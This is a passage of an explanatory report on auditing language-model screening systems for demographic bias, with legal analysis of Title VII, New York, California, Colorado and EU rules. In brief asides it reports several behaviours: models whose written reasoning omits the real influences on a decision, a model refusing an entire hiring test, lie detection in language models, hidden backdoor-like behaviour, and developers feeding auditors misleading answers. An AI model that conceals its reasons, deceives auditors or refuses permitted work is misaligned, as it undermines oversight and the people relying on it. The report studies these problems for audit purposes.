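They also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. For each variable, such as credit history or savings, they estimated the share of variation in the model's ratings that it explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The gender direction therefore seems fairly separate from the financial information.

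The judicial results are harder to interpret. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 points. Yet steering towards the Black end of the race direction made all four convict more often. The researchers note that the models often associated a written sentence with a different group from the one it was labelled with, which probably explains why the dialect and stated-race tests disagree. The stated-race result measures how the models respond to prompts that state the defendant's race, so an auditor can't use the steering score to dismiss it.

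The legal model's score also fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the researchers used a direction derived from different texts, possibly because the two directions came from different layers. For convictions, the steering score had the same sign with either direction in every model, but its size can evidently depend on the auditor's choices.

### Does steering reflect what happens in use?

A steering score is not a gap between real applicants. If the effect is linear and runs entirely through the steered direction, the gap should be roughly

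gap ≈ S × (average λ for group A − average λ for group B)

where S is the score and each applicant's λ is their natural position along the direction. Suppose women's and men's loan applications differ by only 0.2 on this scale. A score of −5.1 then implies a gap of about 1 point.

Steering can also put a model into a state that no real input produces. Suppose z is an application's projection on the gender direction, and every real application has a z between −1.5 and 1.5. If a later layer subtracts max(0, z − 2) from the application's score, steering an application to z = 3 would lower its score by 1, although this rule never affects a real applicant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses "hidden pathways" for mechanisms that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output during an intervention.

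Cyberey and colleagues limit the risk by scaling the direction to the model's range. But they measure that range on sentences chosen to convey gender or race, not on loan applications, and they acknowledge that this range may not represent the cases in an audit. They also apply the same push at every token, whereas a real application might convey gender at only a few.

An auditor can check for this problem by comparing steered activations with natural ones, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does in a study of how models state their confidence. Its interventions kept activations within the range of natural variation, with cosine similarities to the originals above 0.99. Similar disturbances at the next token had a markedly different effect, so general disruption was unlikely to explain the results. An auditor can also change the steering method. *Manifold Steering Reveals the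 Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a curved surface that represents natural activations, instead of in a straight line.

The most convincing check is to reproduce the bias with realistic inputs and no steering. The test with names did this for credit scoring, but the judicial results have no comparable support.

### Auditing closed models with fewer queries

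Outside auditors can only send inputs to a closed model, not steer it, and a thorough audit may need thousands of inputs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by choosing each input based on the model's earlier answers. They measure the difference in AUC between two groups, where AUC here reflects how well the model's scores rank the texts.

The auditor starts with a large set of texts labelled with the correct answer and the relevant group, and sends a few of them to the model. The auditor then trains two small models that both reproduce the model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. Next, the auditor sends the model the texts on which the small models disagree most, retrains the small models with the new answers, and repeats this until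 the range is narrow enough.

To estimate the gap to within 0.02 in a hate speech detector, this method needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. But the researchers had built a large gap of about 0.14 into that detector. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed professions from biographies and had a natural gap of about 0.02 to 0.045, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the advantage shrank to 148 queries against 212. That tolerance is too loose to be useful here, because an auditor who guessed that the gap was zero would be within it.

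The method makes it easier to measure a known kind of gap in a known set of texts. It can't reveal a bias that doesn't appear in those texts. The range may also be wrong if the small models can't imitate the large one well enough.

Any measure based on averages can miss bias that appears only in rare cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define disparity as the largest difference between any two groups' average outcomes, and note that rare kinds of input barely affect it. Suppose a screener rejects every woman who mentions a particular disability but otherwise treats men and women equally. If one woman in 1,000 mentions it, the overall gap between men's and women's rejection rates is at most 0.1 percentage points. Their method therefore also identifies the kinds of input with the largest disparities.

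The method can also account for a company changing some of its model's answers during an audit to hide a bias. It still works if the company alters each comparison between groups with a probability below one half, although it may need more queries.

### What a certificate covers

Some researchers offer a formal certificate of how often a model gives unbiased responses. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, begin with a distribution Δ of prompt sets. The prompts in each set are identical except for the demographic group they mention. A bias detector D compares the model's responses and returns zero if it finds no bias. The certificate gives a range for

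C = P(D(responses) = 0), for a prompt set drawn at random from Δ

The auditor draws independent prompt sets and calculates a confidence interval for C from the number that give unbiased results. If 990 of 1,000 sets do, the 95% interval runs from 98.2% to 99.5%. The method requires no access to the model's internals, and the interval applies to the whole distribution, including prompts the auditor never tried.

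A certificate covers only prompts from the distribution it was computed for. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues added different kinds of text before the same questions, including random tokens and mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Each kind defines a separate distribution and needs its own certificate. If the company added a description of its culture to the screening model's prompts, a certificate based on short prompts would no longer apply. This change has revealed large gaps in other models.

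The certificate also depends on the detector. If the detector in the example misses half of the biased responses, about 20 sets in 1,000 are biased, not 10, and the true share of unbiased results is about 98.0%, below the certified range. Even a correct certificate gives only an average rate, so the model could still be biased every time on a small group of prompts.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language for defining these distributions. An auditor can describe the scenarios as a network of related items, and the program uses it to build random prompts. This makes it easier to update a certificate when the way people use the model changes. Exact mathematical verification of a network's internals might offer a stronger guarantee, but the researchers explain that current methods can't handle models of this size.

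### Combining the two kinds of audit

Audits of a model's internals and of its behaviour can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A search or steering test can suggest inputs the auditor would not otherwise try, as the credit study illustrates, and a behavioural test can then measure the disparity. Behavioural results can also guide the search. If a gap appears only for finance jobs, the auditor should examine the model's activations on CVs for those jobs and test whether a direction found there causes the gap.

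But both kinds of audit can miss the same bias. Neither is likely to find a bias against a group that nobody thought to check, or one that appears only in a realistic context that the auditor left out. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help, because it can omit the influence of race or gender. In theory, someone who trains a model can also deliberately hide behaviour that no efficient test will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

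Using both methods on the same texts can therefore give an auditor too much confidence. Suppose 20% of possible biases do not show up on the auditor's test CVs, and each method independently finds 90% of the rest. Each method then misses 28% of all biases. An auditor who assumed these misses were independent would expect both methods to miss only about 8%. In fact, both miss about 21%, and improving either method can't bring this figure below 20%. To get below 20%, the auditor has to test the model on different CVs, jobs or prompts.

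## What does the law require of organisations that use language models?

Suppose the screening model invites 20% of men and 15% of women to interview, and a rejected applicant sues the company. In its defence, the company submits a report from the auditor, who found no gender feature inside the model. Where liability depends on outcomes, the applicant can make an initial case using only the interview rates. The model's internals could matter more where liability depends on intent.

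Most of the laws below start from outcomes, and none requires a search of a model's activations. They differ in who has to test for bias and in how much weight a result showing no bias carries.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must test for bias | What a clean audit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | In force, with little federal enforcement of disparate impact | Nobody | Gives no immunity |
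| Local Law 144 (New York City) | In force | Employers, through an independent auditor | Satisfies the duty to audit |
| Employment rules (California) | In force since October 2025 | Nobody | Counts as evidence, depending on its quality |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Gives no immunity |
| AI Act (EU) | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Providers | Helps show compliance with the Act only |

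### Disparate impact under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment, where an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of such a trait, and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent.

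A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt.

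Title VII also says that a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. An applicant who challenges a language model should therefore not have to identify which feature caused the disparity, though this is an inference from the statute.

US agencies have used the four-fifths guideline since 1978 to judge whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, calls it the standard threshold for adverse impact in hiring, and Bommasani and colleagues used the same 80% standard. The screening model's selection-rate ratio is 15% / 20% = 0.75, which is below 0.8 and so suggests adverse impact. With 1,000 women applying, the model would have had to invite 160 instead of 150 to reach the threshold.

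The guideline is only a rule of thumb, because the number of applicants also matters. If the model invites 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.75, but the gap is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, the same rates give a gap of 2.9 standard errors. The guidelines also allow differences that leave the ratio above 0.8 to count as adverse impact when they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 10,000 of each and rates of 20% and 17%, for example, the ratio is 0.85 but the gap is 5.5 standard errors.

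Fair results later in the hiring process don't excuse an unfair first stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, 48 Black and 259 White candidates took a written test for promotion. The pass rates were 54% and 80%, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones, and argued that this result answered the complaint. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1982. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) summarises the ruling as allowing claimants to challenge a discriminatory component even where the overall result is balanced. The company therefore couldn't defend its screening model by showing that its interviewers later hired equal shares of men and women.

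Title VII also protects men and White applicants, which matters because the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured mostly favoured women and Black candidates. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that claimants from majority groups face no higher burden of proof than other claimants.

### The federal retreat

The US government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December, the Department of Justice rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money.

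None of this changed the text of Title VII, as Chang points out, and rejected applicants can still sue. A company is now less likely to face a federal investigation, but a court would apply about the same legal test to an applicant's claim.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring a bias audit. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

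The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths guideline, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant who sues under another law.

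Using the median can hide a disparity. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the employer interviews only the top 10%, about 12.2% of men and 7.8% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.64. The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers under certain conditions. The study of 4.2 million applications showed that pooled results can hide disparities in particular jobs.

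Compliance seems poor. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law's definition and publish nothing. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

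A feature-finding audit would not satisfy Local Law 144, because it produces no selection rates.

### California's rules on anti-bias testing

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, ban automated decision systems that discriminate on a protected basis, including through a proxy. The rules don't require employers to test their hiring tools, but a court that hears a discrimination claim under them, or a defence to it, can consider whether the employer tested for bias. It can also consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did in response.

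Of the laws covered here, this one gives the clearest role to a search that finds no bias feature. The company could offer the result as evidence of diligence, but the applicant could question the search's efficacy, which is close to asking for its detection rate. If the auditor never ran a positive control, the company would have little evidence to answer with. It would also have to explain why it looked for a gender feature but didn't compare interview rates, or why it compared them, found a gap and kept using the model. How much weight courts will give such evidence is still uncertain.

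The rules also cover outside suppliers. Chang quotes the rules' definition of an employer's "agent", which includes anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, even through an automated system. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were also considering bills that would impose new testing and transparency duties on employers and developers.

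### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether a supplier can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024, the judge in Mobley v. Workday dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of the employer, and the judge reasoned that software that recommends some candidates and rejects others takes part in the decision. In May 2025, she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.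 Workday disputes that the federal age-discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and in March 2026 it asked for permission to appeal early.

On 22 June 2026, the judge in Mobley v. Workday let claims under California law continue, even for applicants outside California seeking jobs elsewhere, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). HR Dive reports that Workday had not disputed that it designed and ran its job screening tools from its California headquarters. The judge removed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. A ruling earlier that month had attracted attention but changed little, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

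The judge also let a disability claim based on proxies continue. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software screened her out because of patterns linked to medical leave, treatment and recovery, such as gaps in her employment history. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability."

This is close to the defence that a model has no bias feature. Even if true, it doesn't answer the claim, because a tool that never uses disability as a factor can still reject people for employment gaps caused by their disabilities. Workday also said it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Good evidence of that would be a much better answer, because it concerns outcomes.

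These rulings decide only which claims can proceed. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Chang expects the case to take a few more years to reach summary judgment, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

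The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires developers and deployers to provide information. It applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone, such as one on a job, a loan or housing. Developers must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers, who must tell people that they use such a system. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can also ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs to know the main factors behind the system's output, but the developer doesn't have to disclose the model's weights.

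The law is due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026) that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objects that Colorado's new law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it. But people can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and under the new law, complying with it is no defence. The new law also divides fault between developers and deployers by their share of responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or agreed and the system materially influenced the decision.

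### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It places most of the duties on bias on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A provider that searched only the model's activations would not meet this duty, which applies to the data.

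A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as those that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but most private employers don't have to.

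Under the Act as adopted in 2024, however, an employer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that sets up a general chatbot to screen CVs could therefore take on the provider's duties without training a model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that the Act lists as high-risk. National Law Review notes that these include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. Systems already on the market by the new start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a supplier launches a screening tool in November 2027, the duties might not apply to it for years. It is unclear whether replacing the language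 model inside such a tool would count as a significant change, though it seems likely.

The same regulation makes some bias tests easier, although it does not require deployers to test. They may now process sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards, and show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A company that wanted to compare interview rates by ethnicity would therefore have to explain why swapping names on invented CVs was inadequate.

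Older EU laws against discrimination already apply. They ban indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As under Title VII, the applicant doesn't have to prove intent.

### How a court might treat a null result

No court appears to have ruled on a feature-finding audit, so its value has to be inferred from these rules. Under Title VII, the company's report would be of little help at the first step, because finding no gender feature doesn't change the interview rates. At the second step, the company has to show that the model selects people for reasons related to the job. That would require evidence that the model's choices predict job performance, which a search for a gender feature can't provide.

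An internal search could matter most at the third step, and a positive result might matter more than a null one. If the auditor found a gender direction, and removing it closed the gap without making the model worse at choosing good employees, the applicant could present the edited model as a less discriminatory alternative. If the search found nothing, the company could argue that this particular repair wasn't available, but the applicant could still propose a different prompt, cut-off or model.

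A null result is more relevant to a claim of intentional discrimination. If neutralising gender information left the model's decisions unchanged, that would be some evidence that they did not depend on gender, though its strength would depend on how often the search detects such information when it is present. But courts usually consider what people intended. A manager who knew that the model rejected more women, and kept it for that reason, could not use the null result as a defence.

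In US cases of intentional discrimination, an employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law can also protect it from punitive damages. A careful audit might count as such an effort, but a search that the employer chose because it was unlikely to find anything probably would not.

### Should the duty fall on developers or deployers?

Only someone with access to a model's weights can search its activations. For a closed model, that is usually the developer, while the company using it sees only inputs and outputs. For an open-weight model, the company can run the search itself. Chang argues that a company using such a model also bears the liability alone, because an employer that downloads a model delegates nothing to its publisher.

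The main argument for placing the duty on developers is that they know how they trained the model and can change it. A developer can also fix a fault once for every customer. In the hiring study, few of the employers that shared a vendor could have investigated its models as well as the vendor could. If only deployers were liable, developers would have less reason to look for faults.

Chang argues that liability would not cripple the suppliers' industry, since staffing agencies and recruiters have faced similar liability for decades. Chang would also limit it to suppliers that take part in the hiring decision. A supplier of a searchable database would not be liable, but one whose software rejects applicants automatically would be. If the software only makes recommendations, liability would depend on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them.

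The case for placing the duty on deployers is that bias depends on how they use the model. The deployer chooses the job, the prompt and the cut-off, and each choice can change the size of the gap between groups. The deployer also knows which qualifications the job needs and who got an interview. A developer that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a customer uses it for hiring. The EU regulation also recognises that deployers can themselves cause bias.

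Employers remain responsible even when they can't see inside the model. Chang notes that they can still audit its outputs, override its decisions, switch off features or end the contract. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the hiring study, told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, not the vendor. *Mobley* may make vendors liable too, but it has not removed employers' liability.

According to Chang, vendors and employers normally divide the risk through indemnity clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. Colorado's new law limits this by voiding clauses that would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance.

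On balance, deployers are better placed to measure disparities in their own decisions, and developers are better placed to explain and repair them. This division works only if developers share what they know, but the current rules leave gaps. Colorado requires developers to disclose known limitations but not to look for unknown ones, so a developer that has never tested its system for bias has no known bias to report. If a company builds its own screening tool on a general-purpose model not marketed for hiring, there may be no developer under the Colorado law, and nobody would be required to give the company documentation.

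## What should a deploying organisation test and report?

Most of the laws described above don't require a deployer to test for bias, so a company can meet its legal duties without knowing whether its screening model treats applicants fairly. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a model with so many uses, but that one can specify the steps its providers and deployers should each follow, which for a deployer begin before the first test.

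### Setting the standard in advance

The company should first write down which decision it is testing, which groups it will compare and how large a difference it will accept, both as a gap and as a ratio. If it sets that limit after seeing the results, it can pick one that the model meets. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, describes a system for writing statistical reports that scored 0.92 on average. It would have failed two measures if the minimum for each had been 0.80. The researchers had set no minimums in advance, and they treat that omission as a finding.

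### Testing the system in use

The auditor should test the model with the company's own prompt, cut-off and type of CV, because a realistic prompt can reveal gaps that a simple one doesn't. Using real rather than invented material may also affect the results. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing details such as a defendant's name altered 10.0% of decisions on cases drawn from real criminal justice data, but 2.8% on invented cases. The first figure comes from one model and the second from 11 models combined, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference.

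A general bias benchmark is a poor substitute for testing the deployed system. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten leading models and found that the tests ranked the models differently. On two of the tests, including BBQ, the models gave almost only neutral answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer the hiring test at all. In a live screening system, an applicant could lose an interview because of a refusal, so the auditor should count refusals separately for each group.

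Internal searches are most useful for explaining a gap and suggesting new tests. For example, if latents for career breaks differ between accepted and rejected applicants, the auditor can add and remove career breaks in the applications and measure how the decisions change.

The model's written reasoning can also suggest tests, but some influences never appear in it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for these unmentioned influences. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned 78–87% of the candidate factors in university admissions, but only 35–57% in loan decisions. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed a larger share of the candidate factors in loan decisions than in admissions.

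### Access, data and computing power

Companies that use closed models can't search their internals, but this matters less for measuring a gap between two groups than for explaining it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate those gaps. They varied the number of answers each auditor received, the size of its network and how much of the classifier's internals it had access to.

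For auditors with larger networks, seeing more answers reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to language models, but the reasoning should.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many answers they collected. They did better when they could also see the model's raw score and internal layers. A company without that access can reduce the risk of cheating by sending its test CVs through the same service that handles real applicants, so that the vendor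 can't easily tell which CVs are tests.

The third experiment tested lie detection in four language models. On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer slightly outperformed an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (AUC 0.92 versus 0.90). But even with full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. Access to internals therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will find an unfamiliar problem.

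Before buying a closed model, the company should ask the vendor:

- Which exact version answers each request, and how much notice will customers get before it changes?
- Which groups and tasks has the vendor tested for bias, and how large a gap could those tests detect?
- Did the vendor train the model on tests that swap names or other demographic details?
- If the vendor searched the model's internals, how many planted biases did the same search find?

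The vendor could also search the model's internals using the company's CVs, without sharing the weights. If the vendor refuses, the company should rely on output tests and report that nobody searched the internals for this use. Searching a similar open-weight model might help the company choose tests, but it is not evidence about the vendor's closed model.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes a model on a particular date, and the vendor may change the model soon afterwards. Facchini (2026) studied this in *Auditing a Moving Target* with an investment task. Models from five providers read a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, submitting 216 profiles 25 times each in every run, for a total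 of 248,400 calls.

The main bias was a preference for founders from elite universities such as Harvard over those from universities such as Utah. University is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair. The preference was useful for this study because it was large and appeared in every model.

Only one of the four models tested in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Its average premium for elite founders had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The overall pattern of nine effects had changed significantly (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after Facchini corrected for the nine comparisons and allowed for the small number of founder names.

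The prompts were identical in both years, and another run five weeks after the second audit gave almost the same elite premium. Facchini had not recorded the model version used in 2025, so the cause of the change is unknown.

The newer models that replaced the original four also favoured elite founders, but in a different way. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the extra amount that elite founders got fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk. Someone auditing hiring could make a similar mistake by comparing the scores of interviewed candidates without checking who got an interview.

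For three of the four pairs, Facchini tested the successor a year after the original, so the differences could partly reflect other changes over that year. Both models in the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, which avoids this problem. The successor's elite premium was €24,987, against €12,966 for the original, but the difference was not significant after correction.

Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The evidence that the bias is shared is strong. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the main pitch, and in October it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The evidence on how quickly results expire is weaker, because Facchini repeated the test on each model only once and couldn't estimate how much results normally vary between runs. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's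 premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model had changed.

Customers can't count on being warned when a model changes. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months but gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses didn't show the change. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

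An audit should therefore expire when something important changes, even if its end date is months away. Facchini recommends a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical fingerprint that some vendors attach to responses. A company should also repeat the audit when it changes its prompt, cut-off or type of job. A fixed end date is still useful because some changes come without notice. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls the version, but its applicants and jobs can still change.

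### Monitoring and appeals

After launch, the company should record the model version and prompt behind every decision. It can rerun a fixed set of CV pairs each month to detect changes in the model, and compare real interview rates by job to detect changes in who is applying. The company should audit any successor model before switching to it.

Rejected applicants should be able to ask for a human review. The reviewer should read the CV without seeing the model's answer or explanation, since the explanation may leave out the real reason. An applicant may also know something that no test covered, for example that cancer treatment caused a gap in their employment. If reviewers often overturn rejections of people with employment gaps, the auditor should test how the model treats those gaps.

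Appeals can't replace audits, because applicants who appeal may not be typical. People also can't appeal against a model if they don't know the company uses one, so the company needs to tell them.

### Reporting standards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting audits. An audit card describes who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also sets out the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

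Current reports often omit this information. Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only seven described the auditors' access or resources, and only three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the auditors were selected. None stated what would make its results out of date. These reports covered AI evaluations in general, so reports on bias audits may be more or less complete.

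*Position* (2026) proposes a similar format for fairness tests, adding the range of prompts, the variation between repeated runs, refusals and comparisons between versions. But a complete report can still describe a poor test, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present thorough documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

Internal searches need their own standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods weren't comparable.

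Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether a method also "finds" something in a random model, test causes by intervening, and report cases that don't fit. For sparse autoencoders, they also suggest measuring how often a latent activates when its concept is present. They want researchers to develop such guidelines together and warn against treating them as a definitive checklist. For a null result, the most important addition is a positive control, which means running the search on a model known to have the bias, because testing a random model doesn't show how often the search misses a real bias, only how often it raises a false alarm.

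### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, don't give a deployer enough to judge a hiring model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists three bias and integrity evaluations: political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity. Anthropic's card from June lists the same three. The emphasis on politics reflects Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which calls political even-handedness the "lens" through which the company trains Claude and evaluates it for bias.

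The September card also covers analyses of the model's internals, but in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is, not the part on bias. Its executive summary doesn't state how small a bias the tests could detect. In the same summary, Anthropic is more careful about a test on influence campaigns, classifying the result as inconclusive partly because the test appears saturated. Organisations should treat a near-perfect score on a saturated bias test with the same caution.

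The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention demographic bias. A correction to the alignment section states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat also applies to bias tests, but a deployer also needs a number, such as the smallest gap that a test would usually detect.

### A model report

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers and asks an auditor to search it. A short report of a null result might look like this, with invented figures:

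| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Open model with 48 layers; exact version and prompt on file; invites or rejects applicants for customer service jobs |
| Standard, fixed before testing | Interview rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points |
| Attributes searched | Gender, and race (Black and White applicants only). Not tested: age, disability, other racial groups, combinations |
| Internal search | Linear probes and differences of group means at 12 layers, at the name and the final token, followed by ablation |
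| Search result | No responsible direction found. Removing the strongest gender direction reduced the gender gap by 0.1 points (90% interval −0.4 to 0.6) |
| Positive control | Found 14 of 20 planted gender gaps of 5 points (95% interval 46% to 88%); 1 false alarm in 20 copies without a planted gap. No control for race |
| Smallest detectable effect | Search: unknown below 5 points. Name swaps: 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.1 points |
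| Name swaps, 4,000 pairs each | Men ahead of women by 1.0 point (90% interval 0.4 to 1.6); Black ahead of White applicants by 0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.7) |
| Real applicants | Invited 190 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 2.0 points (90% interval −0.8 to 4.8) |
| Expiry | 5 June 2027, or sooner if the model, prompt, cut-off or type of job changes |

If the company summarised the same audit as "no bias was found", it would leave out that the model favours men by about 1 point when only the name changes. That difference is within the tolerance, but the auditor doesn't know what causes it. The gap between real applicants could be nearly 5 points, so the auditor can't say whether that gap meets the standard. If it is that large, something other than names, such as career breaks, may be responsible.

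The full report also gives critics details to check. They can point out that the search missed 6 of the 20 planted gaps, or that nobody tested whether it could find a racial bias. An organisation could write the same short sentence even if its search had no chance of finding anything.

If there is room for only one sentence, the company could write: "Our search, which found 14 of 20 planted 5-point gender gaps, did not identify a cause for men's 1-point advantage in name-swap tests."

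### Can small companies afford this?

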